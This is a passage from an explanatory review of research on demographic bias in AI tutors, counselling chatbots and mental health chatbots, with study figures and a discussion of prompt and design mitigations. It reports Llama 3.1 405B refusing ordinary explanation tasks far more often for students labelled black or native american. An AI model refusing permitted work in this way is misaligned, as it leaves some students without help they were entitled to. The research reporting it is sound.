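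Differences by income were the largest on average, and both income and disability produced large gaps between particular labels. Race and gender produced the smallest differences. The summary scores use absolute values, as *EduFair-Bench* does, so they mostly show the size of the differences rather than their direction. They are also standardised within each category, so they don't show how many grade levels separated two students.

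The direction of the bias sometimes changed with the task. GPT-4o chose harder news articles for physically disabled and neurodivergent students than for students without those labels, but it wrote easier explanations for them. When choosing articles, several models gave students labelled "expert" easier texts than expected, so the difficulty of the chosen text is not a reliable guide to the ability a model assumed.

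GPT-4o explained exchange rates to a low-income student through a friend who swaps apples for oranges, but assumed that a high-income student might be involved in international business. It told a Christian student that plumbing is a way to look after God's gift of clean water. All the models often answered the Hispanic student in Spanish, although the request was in English. Each of these responses could suit some student, but the prompt gave only a label for the student. It also told the models to suit the student's experience and prior knowledge, which pushed them to guess.

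Llama 3.1 405B refused to choose an explanation more than 90% of the time for students labelled "black" or "native american" and less than 20% of the time for everyone else. A real student would have received no explanation in these cases. The researchers removed the refusals before calculating the bias scores, so the small racial differences in that task's scores do not include the difference in refusal rates, which was the clearest.

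Gupta, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding Disadvantage*, extended this work to university-level students in India and the United States. They combined labels into 100 profiles for each country and tested four models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Explanations for the most privileged and most marginalised profiles differed by up to 2.55 grade levels. Single labels usually had smaller effects. GPT-4o mini's explanations of problems from India's engineering entrance exam were 0.43 grade levels simpler for low-income Indian students than for high-income ones, and 0.61 simpler for low-income Americans. Disabled students generally got simpler explanations, although one model gave disabled Indian students harder ones. Most comparisons by race or caste were not significant.

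Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that plainer English could help students who are less fluent in it, but object that the models inferred this need from identity alone. Grade level alone also can't show whether a simpler explanation is better. In one pair of replies about finding the phase angle in a circuit with a lamp and a capacitor, the reply to a high-income student from an elite institute scored at grade 18.7, and the reply to a disabled, low-income student from a rural area scored at 8.4. Both had the same length limit, but the simpler reply used it up on basic concepts, while the harder one reached the later steps.

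But the harder reply contains a mistake. It subtracts the lamp's 100 volts from the supply's 200 to get 100 volts across the capacitor, which doesn't work with alternating current. The correct voltage is about 173. The reply still gets the correct angle, but a student who learned the method from it would get other problems wrong. Readability formulas can't detect an error like this, so a higher grade level doesn't prove that the teaching is better.

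### Tutoring products

All of these experiments used general models with instructions to teach. A real tutoring product adds its own instructions and may have much more information about the student. *Evaluating an AI Tutor for Bias Across Different Foundation Models* (Vinodh, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) addressed this setting more directly by examining a single AI tutor on several underlying models. Zhao and colleagues cite the study as evidence of demographic bias in deployed commercial tutors, but say that earlier work of this kind did not measure teaching strategies such as withholding answers. Comparing underlying models is useful because a company can replace a tutor's model without changing anything else that students see.

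UPchieve, a tutoring nonprofit, used AI to assess students' maths and compared the AI's scores with standardised test scores across racial groups. UPchieve's *Investigating Racial Bias in AI-Powered Math Assessments* reports no statistically significant bias, but warns that flattery, unreliable answers and sensitivity to the wording of prompts could still harm students of colour and those from low-income families. UPchieve later launched a feature that forecasts students' test performance and recommends topics to practise.

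### School counselling and low-income students

Schools make many judgements about students besides forecasts, such as who joins an advanced class or which college to suggest. *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on such judgements, telling them to act as a school counsellor with 15 years of experience. The researchers wrote 900 short cases covering ten kinds of decision. Some contained almost no information about the student ("A student is being evaluated for college recommendations"), while others gave grades and attendance.

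Each case had 15 versions, one about "a student" and 14 that labelled the student by race and gender, social class or immigrant background. The models answered three questions about every version, which produced 243,000 answers. Each answer was a single letter, which the researchers converted to a score from 1 to 4. On one question, for example, 1 meant a future in the service industry and 4 meant a professional career.

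The study therefore contains no emotional language. It can show that a model's output reflects lower expectations of a student, but not whether the model would express them kindly. A counselling chatbot's reply could be very warm and still steer someone away from university.

The models' scores differed most clearly by social class. When cases gave minimal information, the models scored low-income students 0.59 points lower in graduation planning than "a student" and affluent students 0.39 points higher, a gap of almost one point on a scale that covers only three. In college counselling, the figures were −0.42 and +0.47. These gaps shrank considerably when the case included grades and attendance.

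The researchers made 756 comparisons between a labelled student and "a student", across six kinds of decision for which the three questions could be combined. Of these, 111 (14.7%) were significant after a correction that should keep false alarms to about 5% of significant results, or around six of the 111. Repeated runs of one model also gave similar answers (correlation 0.89). This is much firmer evidence than *EduFair-Bench* provides of a difference with a clear direction.

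The racial results were mixed and don't fit a simple account of prejudice against minorities. With minimal information, the models rated Black girls 0.37 points higher and Asian girls 0.36 points higher than an unlabelled student in college counselling. They rated Hispanic boys 0.36 points lower for extracurricular activities and 0.28 points lower for gifted programmes. These comparisons are with an unlabelled student, not a White student. If a White label also raises the score, as it did with at least one of the models, a positive figure for Black girls doesn't mean that they were rated higher than White girls.

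Having any label sometimes mattered more than which label it was. When the case vaguely described the student as inconsistent and disengaged, the models rated almost every labelled group higher than the unlabelled student, with Black boys rated 0.56 points higher for gifted programmes. The models may have treated a mention of background as a reason to give the student the benefit of the doubt. This resembles the softer comments Black students received on their essays, though a higher rating could give a student opportunities that missing criticism could not.

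One question asked whether a student's difficulties came from lack of effort or from outside circumstances. When the case described the student in vague but favourable terms, the models attributed the difficulties to lack of effort more for immigrant and working-class students than for an unlabelled student, by about a quarter of a point. When the case gave average grades and attendance, the direction of the difference reversed. A chatbot that explained its choice to the student might therefore sound accusing in one conversation and sympathetic in another.

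GPT-5.2 showed no significant average difference for 13 of the 14 labels, while Grok 4.1 Fast showed the largest difference between rich and poor students. These averages have the opposite weakness to those in *EduFair-Bench*. Adamczyk and colleagues kept the signs when they averaged over different kinds of decision, so a model that favoured a group in one kind and penalised it in another could appear neutral. For example, DeepSeek Chat's average for low-income students was only −0.03, but this is weak evidence of how it would respond to low-income students when given almost no other information about them.

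The direction of class bias can also change with the task. In *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'* (2025), models judging college applicants strongly favoured those who qualified for fee waivers or would be the first in their family to attend college, but also modestly favoured those from richer postcodes and private schools. A fee waiver indicates low income, so the same student could gain from the waiver and lose from a poorer postcode. Perhaps the models have learned that admissions offices are supposed to reward students who succeed despite disadvantage, an idea that has less influence when a counsellor is guessing a student's future career.

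Models show more familiar stereotypes when they recommend courses and universities. *Where Should I Study?* (2025) found that models steered women towards social sciences and development studies, and men towards engineering and computer science. Between 52% and 80% of recommendations were for institutions in the United States or the United Kingdom, which are of little use to students who can't afford to move there. The models also disproportionately recommended gender studies and social work to transgender users.

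## Whether a different reply harms the user

In most of the experiments described so far, no real user received the chatbots' replies. The students were invented, and the people who had posted on support forums never saw what the chatbots wrote. Such experiments can show that a reply was cooler or left out a criticism, but not that anyone felt worse or learned less because of it. Whether a reply harms the user depends on what the user does next, and most of the evidence about that involves human therapists and teachers.

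### From feeling misread to giving up

The nurse who asked for help with her shifts and got a paragraph about prejudice might feel misread. She might then trust the assistant less, tell it less about herself, and stop using it before it had helped her sleep. Psychotherapy researchers study similar problems as *ruptures*, which are strains or breakdowns in the *therapeutic alliance*. The alliance consists of the bond between client and therapist and their agreement on goals and how to reach them.

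The wording of a reply affects whether people feel understood. In *Empathy on Demand*, Bergner, Winder and Hildebrand (2026) had 431 people read a case of online harassment and then rate supportive replies from GPT-4o, mental health professionals and untrained people. The participants rated GPT-4o above the professionals for taking the person's perspective (d = 0.53, medium) and for validating their feelings (d = 0.80, large). These qualities made people feel more heard and more confident that they could cope. But the participants were responding to a scenario, and the study did not compare user groups or test replies that wrongly blamed someone's identity.

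*Addressing Racial and Ethnic Microaggressions in Therapy* (Owen, Tao and colleagues, 2014) provides the closest human evidence on identity. A microaggression is a remark or act that slights someone's group, often unintentionally. Of 120 ethnic minority clients at a university counselling centre, 53% reported at least one from their therapist, and clients who reported more of them rated their alliance with the therapist lower. About three-quarters of those affected had never discussed it with the therapist, and they rated the alliance lower than clients who had. These are correlations, and a client who already disliked a therapist might notice more slights.

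Clients who have a weaker alliance with their therapist tend to have worse outcomes. Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues (2018) combined 295 studies in *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* and found a correlation of 0.28 between alliance and outcome, which means alliance accounts for about 8% of the variation in outcomes. The correlation was almost the same for therapy over the internet. In *Dropout and Therapeutic Alliance*, Sharf, Primavera and Diener (2010) combined 11 studies and found that clients who dropped out had reported clearly weaker alliances than those who stayed (d = 0.55). Part of the association probably arises because clients who are already getting better tend to think well of their therapist.

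Even if every link is causal, the effect shrinks along the way. Suppose that feeling misread has a correlation of −0.3 with alliance. If it affects the outcome only through the alliance, its correlation with the outcome is

−0.3 × 0.28 ≈ −0.08

which is less than 1% of the variation. One misjudged paragraph is therefore unlikely to change how most people fare, though it could matter a great deal to someone who was already close to giving up.

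In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, a study of 210 adults, Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025) found that users rated their alliance with a purpose-built therapy bot about as highly as patients rate theirs with human therapists. No published study seems to have followed users after a chatbot guessed wrongly about their identity to see whether they disclosed less or stopped using it. A rupture with a chatbot could also differ from one with a therapist, because the nurse can write "this isn't about my religion" without embarrassing anyone and can close the app without missing an appointment.

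The greatest harm from a biased reply may be that it discourages users from confiding in the chatbot. In *Designing Digital Mental Health Tools to Support the Needs of Black Adults*, Black Americans described having few chances to talk about their mental health because they worried about racial bias, and they were receptive to an automated text messaging programme. If a chatbot appeals to people partly because they expect it not to judge them, a reply that seems judgmental could remove their reason for confiding in it.

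The best evidence on trust comes from *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions* (Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 1,343 people in seven Western countries who used chatbots for emotional support. Participants answered questions about whether the chatbot made prejudiced assumptions about their culture, religion, gender or sexuality, and about related issues such as whether it pushed a single view of well-being. With other opinions of the chatbot held constant, a one-standard-deviation rise in perceived bias was associated with a fall of 0.11 in trust and 0.30 in perceived benefits. Through lower trust and perceived benefits, it was also associated with less frequent use (−0.18).

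The survey took place at a single point in time, so it can't show that perceived bias came before the loss of trust. Answers about bias, trust and benefits were closely related, possibly because people who generally dislike a chatbot rate it worse on all three. Perceived bias was significantly associated with lower trust only in Italy and Spain. The study did not compare racial groups.

Its results also suggest that users who lose trust in a chatbot may not stop using it. Among people with a degree, those who trusted the chatbot more used it more. Among people without one, trust made no significant difference, and use depended on practical benefits such as availability at any hour. The same may be true of people who consider themselves worse off, although that result was weaker. People with few alternatives may therefore keep using a chatbot they don't trust, and the harm would then be a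 long period of poor support.

### From easier feedback to weaker work

In education, a different reply harms students most directly when it leaves out criticism. *The Power of Feedback Revisited* (Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie, 2020) combined 435 studies of feedback. Simple rewards and punishments, a category that includes praise, had a small average effect on learning (d = 0.24), while feedback rich in information about the task and how to approach it had a large one (d = 0.99). The studies differed in much besides the type of feedback, so the comparison doesn't measure what happens when a tool replaces one type with the other. It does suggest that students would learn less if a tool withheld feedback.

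Teachers can criticise a student's work and encourage the student at the same time. Yeager, Purdie-Vaughns and colleagues (2014), in *Breaking the Cycle of Mistrust*, had teachers criticise essays by 13-year-olds and attach a short note. One version said the teacher had high standards and knew the student could meet them. About seven in ten Black students who received this note chose to revise their essay, compared with about one in six who received a neutral note. These figures come from the first experiment, which had only 44 students, so the exact size of the effect is very uncertain.

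The clearest evidence of harm from a chatbot concerns lost practice. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand Turkish high school students an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, a version that gave teacher-designed hints, or no AI while they practised maths. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, but on a later exam without it, those students scored 17% lower than students who had practised without AI. The version with hints largely avoided this loss.

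This experiment compared tools, not groups of students. Still, if a tutor gave answers sooner to immigrant students than to others, the immigrant students would probably learn less. It is less clear whether tutors do this, since *EduFair-Bench* found gaps that did not consistently favor one group.

A different reply may also harm the user less directly, through lowered expectations. In a 1960s experiment, Rosenthal and Jacobson told teachers that certain pupils, in fact chosen at random, were about to make rapid progress. They reported that some of these pupils' IQ scores rose more than their classmates'. Critics disputed the result for decades. In *Magnitude of Teacher Expectancy Effects on Pupil IQ*, Raudenbush (1984) reviewed 18 such experiments and found that the effect nearly vanished when teachers had already known their pupils for more than two weeks.

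Jussim and Harber (2005) concluded in *Teacher Expectations and Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* that teachers' expectations do affect students' results, but that the effects are usually small, with correlations of about 0.1 to 0.2, and tend to fade over time. Teachers' expectations predict results mostly because they are accurate. Jussim and Harber also found signs of stronger effects on students from stigmatised groups.

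Raudenbush found that a label matters less once a teacher gets to know a student, which happens within weeks. If a feedback tool keeps no memory of the student between essays, a learning disability designation could matter as much in June as it did in September. However, a teacher who reads the tool's comments before passing them on can correct them, and a student may care less about a program's comments than a teacher's. Nobody seems to have measured whether differences in a chatbot's feedback based on such labels change students' results.

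The weakest link is *stereotype threat*, the idea that people do worse on a test when they fear confirming a negative stereotype about their group. A comment such as "girls like us" might conceivably provoke that fear. Steele and Aronson (1995) found that Black students at Stanford did worse on a hard verbal test when the researchers described it as a measure of ability, after adjusting for earlier test scores (*Stereotype Threat and the Intellectual Test Performance of African Americans*). Nguyen and Ryan (2008) later put the average effect at about a quarter of a standard deviation, in *Does Stereotype Threat Affect Test Performance of Minorities and Women?*

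Later work suggests that average is too high. In *The Influence of Gender Stereotype Threat on Mathematics Test Scores of Dutch High School Students*, Flore, Mulder and Wicherts (2018) fixed their methods in advance, tested 2,064 students, and found no effect on girls' maths scores. That result doesn't settle whether stereotype threat affects Black students in the United States, but it makes stereotype threat a poor basis for claims about chatbots, where no one appears to have tested it.

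### What users say about chatbots

Yam reports that, in a June 2026 Pew survey of 3,488 US adults, White adults were the most pessimistic about chatbots as a source of support. If chatbots gave marginalised users noticeably worse support, we might instead expect those users to rate it lower. The table shows the percentage of each group who said that chatbots do more to help, or more to hurt, people who use them for each problem.

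| Group | Loneliness: help / hurt | Depression: help / hurt | Stress: help / hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 16 / 43 | 14 / 39 | 19 / 31 |
| Hispanic | 23 / 35 | 22 / 31 | 26 / 28 |
| Black | 21 / 30 | 16 / 25 | 23 / 21 |
| Asian (English speakers) | 37 / 25 | 30 / 26 | 34 / 21 |

Black adults were less negative than White adults but were often undecided, with 40% unsure about depression. The question was about chatbot users in general, so many answers came from people with no experience of their own.

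Black and Hispanic adults are also more likely than White adults to ask chatbots about their mental health. KFF (2026), a US health policy research organisation, polled about 1,300 adults and found that 21% of Black, 19% of Hispanic and 12% of White adults had asked AI about their mental health in the past year. Of everyone who had asked, 85% were at least somewhat satisfied with the answers, but KFF does not break that figure down by race.

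*Black Adults Turn to AI for Mental Health Support, Survey Finds* (Gore, 2026) reports a much higher figure from a survey by the news collaborative Word In Black. About four in ten Black adults surveyed used AI for mental health advice, and many doubted that it understood Black experiences. The survey recruited people through open invitations, such as one in The St. Louis American, which probably attracted readers interested in the subject. The doubts deserve attention, but KFF's random sample is a better guide to how many people use AI this way.

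Only a few surveys compare how helpful different groups found the advice they received, and the two American ones disagree. In early 2025, McBain, Bozick and colleagues (2025), in *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents*, surveyed 1,058 people aged 12 to 21. Black users had much lower odds than White users of calling the advice helpful (an adjusted odds ratio of 0.15). If 95% of White users found it helpful, the odds are 19 to 1, and the equivalent for Black users is

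19 × 0.15 = 2.85, or 2.85 / 3.85 ≈ 74%

The confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.04 to 0.65, which would put the figure for Black users between 43% and 93%. The survey had only 103 Black respondents, and if they used chatbots at the average rate, about 13 of them rated the advice.

RAND's larger gap did not reappear in its next survey, in November 2025. McBain and colleagues could not calculate an odds ratio because all 16 Black users gave the same answer. The answer is not reported, but it was almost certainly "helpful", since only 8.3% of all users called the advice unhelpful and some of those were from other groups. Both surveys included too few Black users to establish whether Black teenagers find chatbots less useful.

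A much larger survey in England found little difference between groups in how helpful students found AI for mental health support. *General-purpose AI as a source of mental health support amongst 24,000 adolescents* (Okechukwu, Bear and colleagues, 2026) found that 662 of 24,132 students had used AI for this purpose in the past year. Students from every ethnic minority group were more likely than White students to have used it, and the odds for trans and gender-diverse students were 2.24 times those of the comparison group. About 56% of users found it helpful and 13% unhelpful. Asian students had about twice the odds of finding it helpful, which was the only significant difference between groups in these ratings.

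Asian students were also more likely to want additional support, so the chatbot may have been helpful without meeting their needs. Most of the schools were in Oxfordshire and Liverpool. The helpfulness comparison included 541 users, too few to rule out moderate differences for smaller groups.

Interviews can pick up problems that a three-point rating misses, because the same person can find a chatbot a relief to talk to but its advice poor. Ma, Mei and colleagues (2024) interviewed 18 LGBTQ+ and 13 non-LGBTQ+ chatbot users in *Evaluating the Experience of LGBTQ+ People Using Large Language Model Based Chatbots*. Some LGBTQ+ participants valued a private place to talk and rehearse difficult conversations such as coming out, but they also complained of generic advice that didn't fit their situation. One chatbot suggested that someone facing homophobia at work should quit, without accounting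 for whether they could afford to.

### When the alternative is a biased person or nobody

A chatbot that serves some people worse may still be the best help they can get. In KFF's poll, 30% of uninsured adults had asked AI about their mental health, compared with 14% of insured adults. About a third of low-income people who used AI for health questions said the cost of seeing a provider was a major reason. Replacing the chatbot with a person wouldn't necessarily remove the bias. Reddit users showed a racial gap in empathy similar to GPT-4's, and more than half of the minority clients in Owen and colleagues' study reported a slight from a trained therapist.

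Some people may prefer a machine because they want to avoid being judged or labelled. In *LGBTQ+ experiences of accessing NHS adult mental health services during COVID-19*, bisexual and gender minority patients in England liked being able to refer themselves for therapy because it was anonymous and let them avoid judgement. In a survey of Americans, *Mental Distress, Label Avoidance, and Use of a Mental Health Chatbot*, a wish to avoid the label of mental illness was the only significant predictor of mental health chatbot use among distressed people, though the effects were small.

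The most impressive evidence for this objection comes from NHS Talking Therapies, England's public programme for anxiety and depression. Habicht and colleagues compared 14 local services that added a chatbot called Limbic Access to their websites with 14 similar services that kept an ordinary web form. They counted about 129,400 referrals in total across the three months before and after the launch. The table gives the changes reported in The Mental Elf's *Are chatbots the answer to minimising inequalities in treatment access*.

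| Patients | Services with the chatbot | Comparison services |
|---|---|---|
| All | +15% | +6% |
| Non-binary | +179% | −5% |
| Asian or Asian British | +39% | +8% |
| Black or Black British | +40% | +4% |

The published figure of 15% for the overall increase in referrals may be too low. Referrals rose from 30,690 to 36,070, which is an increase of 17.5%. Dividing the increase by the later total instead of the earlier one gives 15%. Waiting times did not grow significantly more than in the comparison services.

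Services chose whether to adopt the chatbot, so other differences between them could have contributed to the increases. Habicht and colleagues also developed the chatbot, a commercial product. Still, the comparison services make a general rise in demand an unlikely explanation, and the increases for minority patients are large.

The reasons for those increases are less certain. Habicht and colleagues used a language-processing program to sort 42,332 patients' comments into themes. Gender minority patients more often mentioned the absence of a human, while Asian and Black patients more often mentioned realising they needed treatment. The Mental Elf points out that the comments averaged only 51 characters, which leaves little room to explain a decision.

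A referral tool does a much narrower job than a counselling bot. *Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments and Improve Clinical Efficiency* describes how Limbic Access collects a patient's contact details, eligibility, demographic information and answers to standard questionnaires, then attaches them to the patient's record for a clinician. The tool uses some empathetic wording but has little reason to explain why a patient is unhappy. If it misunderstands a patient, a clinician can correct the mistake at the assessment. A counselling bot's replies are the help the user receives, and often nobody else sees them.

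A referral is also only the start of treatment. According to *Short-Form Psychoeducation Videos*, 1.8 million people were referred to Talking Therapies in 2023, 1.2 million attended an initial assessment, and fewer than 700,000 attended a second session. At those rates, 100 extra referrals would lead to about 67 assessments and fewer than 39 second sessions. These rates may be lower for minority patients. *Digital Mental Health Through an Intersectional Lens* cites research in which members of ethnic minorities were 20 to 50% less likely to start using mental health services and 40 to 80% more likely to drop out early. Habicht and colleagues' chatbot may well help more of them start, but a count of referrals can't show how many drop out. Jacqueline Sin, a professor of mental health nursing quoted by Wigmore, called for more research on the effects of better access.

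The study therefore supports using chatbots to bring people into care, but it provides little evidence about how fairly a chatbot would treat people if it provided the care itself. Without a chatbot, some people would still have other support. In the English school survey, 92% of the students who had used AI for support had also turned to family, friends, school, health services or other online sources. In KFF's poll, though, only 42% of adults who had asked AI about their mental health followed up with a professional.

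### How everyone can gain while the gap widens

Suppose two groups of people with depression have no support besides a chatbot. The PHQ-9, a standard questionnaire, scores depression from 0 to 27, and higher scores mean worse symptoms. Without the chatbot, everyone in group A would score 12 after three months and everyone in group B would score 14. With the chatbot, everyone in group A would score 8 and everyone in group B would score 12.

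| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 12 | 14 | 2 |
| This chatbot | 8 | 12 | 4 |
| A chatbot that helped both groups equally | 8 | 10 | 2 |

Every person is better off, and the average improvement in a trial with equal numbers from each group would be three points. But the gap between the groups has doubled, because A gained four points and B gained two. This inequality is a reason to use the version in the last row, which would give group B two more points without making group A worse off. It doesn't justify a ban, because taking the chatbot away would make group B worse off.

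How the gap changes across a whole population also depends on how many people use the chatbot. If 12% of group A and 21% of group B use it, as KFF found for White and Black adults, the average gain across each whole group is

- group A: 0.12 × 4 = 0.48 points
- group B: 0.21 × 2 = 0.42 points

The gap then grows by only 0.06 points. If group B used the chatbot more than twice as often as group A, the gap would shrink, even though each user in group B still got half as much benefit. Wider access can therefore offset worse service in the overall figures, but not for the individual user.

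The comparison with biased humans also leaves out scale. A prejudiced therapist may see a few dozen clients at a time, while one model answers millions of people. A client who leaves a therapist can hope that the next one is different, but someone who changes apps may get the same model under another name. In Goel and colleagues' audit, chatbots blamed suicidal writers' distress on their identity more often for marginalised identities than for majority ones, by 1.7 percentage points. Across a million such conversations with marginalised users, that difference would amount to 17,000 additional replies of this kind. Most of those users would probably dismiss the reply, but some would receive it at the worst moment of their lives.

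Scale also makes the fault easier to correct. A company that finds it can fix it for every user at once, whereas a health service would have to retrain its therapists one by one.

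## Instructions, training and design that reduce the differences

A company that finds biased replies can rewrite the chatbot's instructions, change what information the model receives about the user, retrain the model or redesign the product around it. Rewriting the instructions is the cheapest option because it doesn't require changing the model. It also produced the two most promising results in emotional support, though both have drawbacks.

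### Two prompts for support chatbots

Gabriel and colleagues tried five styles of prompt on GPT-4, and only the instruction to use the poster's race, gender or age left no significant racial gap in empathy. When they told GPT-4 to ignore these attributes, its replies to Black posters were still significantly less empathetic than its replies to posters of unknown race. The researchers cite studies of people in which an explicit reminder of race counteracted implicit bias.

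Unlike GPT-4, GPT-3.5 still showed significant gaps under both instructions, while Mental-LLaMA, a model trained on mental health data, showed none when told to ignore demographics. Even for GPT-4, the lack of a significant gap is weak evidence of equal treatment, because it attributed only 47 of the posts to White writers. The instruction to consider demographics also encourages a model to act on its guesses about race. Empathy scores could rise because more of the writer's distress is blamed on race in the replies, and the researchers did not check for that.

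Goel and colleagues worked with a clinician to write a much more detailed prompt. The model must silently assess the suicide risk and classify each post as crisis, elevated or standard. In a crisis, the reply must express concern, validate the person's distress in one or two sentences, and explain when to call 911. It must then refer the person to the 988 lifeline, encourage them to contact someone they trust, and ask whether they are safe. The prompt limits this reply to about 150 words and forbids general advice, coping exercises and problem-solving.

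The table compares this prompt with the basic request for a kind and helpful reply. The attribution and refusal figures are for writers with marginalised identities.

| Outcome | Basic prompt | Clinician's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Distress attributed to identity, suicidal posts | 1.9% | 0.3% |
| Distress attributed to identity, self-harm posts | 3.6% | 0.8% |
| Gemini's attributions for immigrants, suicidal posts | 14.4% | 0.3% |
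| Llama's refusals, suicidal posts | 13.5% | 0.3% |
| Replies with at least one fault, range across models | 11–61% | 1–5% |

With the clinician's prompt, the models also gave a crisis resource in 93 to 100% of replies.

The prompt does not mention identity, so attributions probably fell because a short crisis message has little room to explain why someone is unhappy. The drawback is that a person worried about rent gets no help with it. The models also engaged less with identity in general, so trans writers probably got fewer referrals to Trans Lifeline. Goel and colleagues do not settle how to keep useful personalisation without the unsupported explanations.

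The prompt did not help every group. With the prompt, MedGemma attributed disabled writers' distress to their disability slightly more often (1.8% of replies to suicidal posts, up from 1.4%). For posts at the standard level, the only instructions are to show empathy and give practical, relevant help, so the prompt may do little for people who are lonely but not suicidal, whose distress the models were most likely to attribute to their identity.

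### Telling a model to be fair

Asking a model to be fair is less reliable than giving it a procedure to follow. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of hiring, found that neither asking models to explain their reasoning nor adding a statement in favour of diversity consistently reduced gender bias.

*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) tested instructions that told models not to discriminate, to ignore race and gender, or to estimate what they would have decided without knowing either. The instructions only partly reduced bias, and they made the models' answers less like those the same models gave when the information was missing. Two models became more likely to answer "yes" when told to ignore race and gender. The instructions may fall short because race and gender remain in the text,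 so the model has to guess how it would have answered without them.

Appeals to fairness can also increase bias in mental health. In *Mental Health Equity in LLMs* (2025), debiasing strategies raised one model's score for bias related to mental health conditions from 0.344 to 0.520. The same model scored 0.014 when the prompt included worked examples. But worked examples do not help every model. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of prompting models about fairness. Worked examples were among the best methods for two strong models, GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.6 Luna, but two small Qwen models did worse with them than with no special prompt.

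### Hiding background or attending to it

The opposite instructions given to GPT-4 reflect a wider dispute. Some people want a model to respond as if it did not know the user's background, while others argue that it has to notice background to treat people fairly.

*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) argues that models should notice differences between groups. One of its test questions concerns a clothing shop that bans headwear. Under US law, the shop may refuse to let a job applicant wear a baseball cap but generally has to accommodate a hijab, so a model that treats the two alike gives the wrong answer. If a Muslim woman told a support chatbot that she was upset about such a rule, a reply that ignored her religion might comfort her without mentioning her legal rights.

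Instructing a model to pay more attention to race could cause a different problem, by making it reply more often with generalizations about a group. One writer in the audit by Goel and colleagues had always supported other people, and felt alone and unnoticed after their only close friend died. When the post began with "I'm Black.", a model replied that this was especially common for Black people, "who are often expected to be the 'strong' or 'happy' ones". Without that sentence, the same model wrote about one-sided friendships, which was much closer to the writer's own account.

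Wang and colleagues measure the two kinds of failure separately. Each of their eight tests has 1,000 questions that call for distinguishing between groups and 1,000 that call for treating them alike. Let *a* be the number of correct distinctions and *f* the number of times the model makes a distinction when it shouldn't. Then

difference awareness = a / 1,000

contextual awareness = a / (a + f)

Suppose a cautious model makes 300 correct distinctions and 30 unwarranted ones. Its difference awareness is 0.30 and its contextual awareness is 300/330, or 0.91. When instructed to pay more attention to groups, it makes 800 correct distinctions and 500 unwarranted ones. Its difference awareness rises to 0.80, but its contextual awareness falls to 800/1,300, or 0.62.

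Real models showed a similar trade-off. Prompts instructing three large models to be unbiased lowered their difference awareness on nearly every test. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would then answer that they weren't. Prompts that encouraged difference awareness increased it, but also made models distinguish between groups when they shouldn't. Wang and colleagues doubt that any single prompt can make a model recognize when a difference matters.

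Experiments that alter a model's internal activity also give mixed evidence on hiding background. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) supports it. The researchers found patterns of activity that represent race and gender in four open models and edited them while the models screened job applicants. Anti-bias prompts had left gaps of up to 7.6%, and editing typically reduced these to below 2.5%. The editing worked even when only the applicant's college hinted at race, and it changed the average acceptance rate by at most 1.8%.

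Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, reduced bias by doing the reverse. They compared Llama 3 70B before and after the training meant to make it helpful and safe. When asked directly, the trained version agreed with stereotypes about Black people 8% of the time, down from 50%. But when asked to match "black" and "white" with good and bad words, it paired "black" with the bad ones 91% of the time, up from 64%. An unbiased model would do so half the time.

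The trained model seemed to treat "black" and "white" as colours, which may have prevented its safety training from taking effect. When the researchers added internal activity associated with race to a smaller Llama model, biased pairings fell from 97% to 71%. The problem depended largely on the words being ambiguous. With names such as DeShawn and Jake, the larger model produced the stereotyped pairing only 38.5% of the time. The finding therefore has limited relevance to support chatbots, because a user who writes "I'm Black" is clearly referring to race.

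As a compromise, Zhang and colleagues have the model first decide whether the situation justifies treating groups differently, and only then answer the question. One pair of questions is about whether to make an effort to recruit more Black Americans as college teachers, where they are underrepresented, or as sewing machine operators, where they are not. The two-step method produced the highest difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and test.

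The model still sometimes fell back on equal treatment in the first step, which moved the error there instead of removing it. Even when the researchers supplied the correct answer for the first step, the final answer did not always improve. The 28 wins are on a measure that rewards noticing differences, so they don't show that the method avoids drawing needless ones. The tests also count some contested value judgements, such as support for affirmative action, as correct answers.

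The two-step approach would suit support chatbots if the first step were to check whether the user had connected their identity to the problem. Callihoo and colleagues similarly propose that a disclosed identity should shape the reply only when it is clearly connected to the user's concern. The woman asking about her hijab has made that connection, while the writer grieving for a friend has not. A chatbot following this rule would miss people who are afraid to bring up discrimination, unless it also asked an open question about what was making things hard.

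### Facts about the student instead of labels

For essay feedback, the dispute is easier to settle because a student's race doesn't affect whether a paragraph needs evidence. The school's software can leave race out of the prompt, which is more reliable than telling the model to ignore it. The writing will still contain some clues to a student's background, especially if the student is still learning English. A teacher can ask for specific help, such as comments in short sentences, without telling the model that the student has a disability.

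Adding relevant facts can also reduce bias. In the school counselling experiment by Adamczyk and colleagues, labelled students' scores differed from an unlabelled student's by an average of 0.19 points when the description was vague and 0.07 when it included concrete information such as grades and attendance. For social class labels, the difference fell from 0.31 with almost no information to 0.08 with average grades and attendance. For racial labels, it fell from 0.15 to 0.06.

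Adamczyk and colleagues suggest that models fill gaps in the information with assumptions about the group. A simple formula shows how this could work:

estimate = w × (what the record suggests) + (1 − w) × (what the label suggests)

Here *w* is the weight the model gives to the record, from 0 to 1. Suppose the label "affluent" alone would lead to a score of 3.4 and "low-income" alone to 2.4. With no record, *w* is 0 and the two students' scores differ by 1 point. If both students have the same grades and *w* is 0.8, the difference shrinks to 0.2. Language models don't explicitly calculate this, but the formula explains why the same label could matter less when there is better evidence.

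More information did not always reduce the bias. DeepSeek Reasoner still rated labelled students 0.29 points higher on average when the case included ordinary grades and attendance. On the question of effort, more information reversed the bias without shrinking it, from 0.25 points against immigrant students to 0.30 points in their favour.

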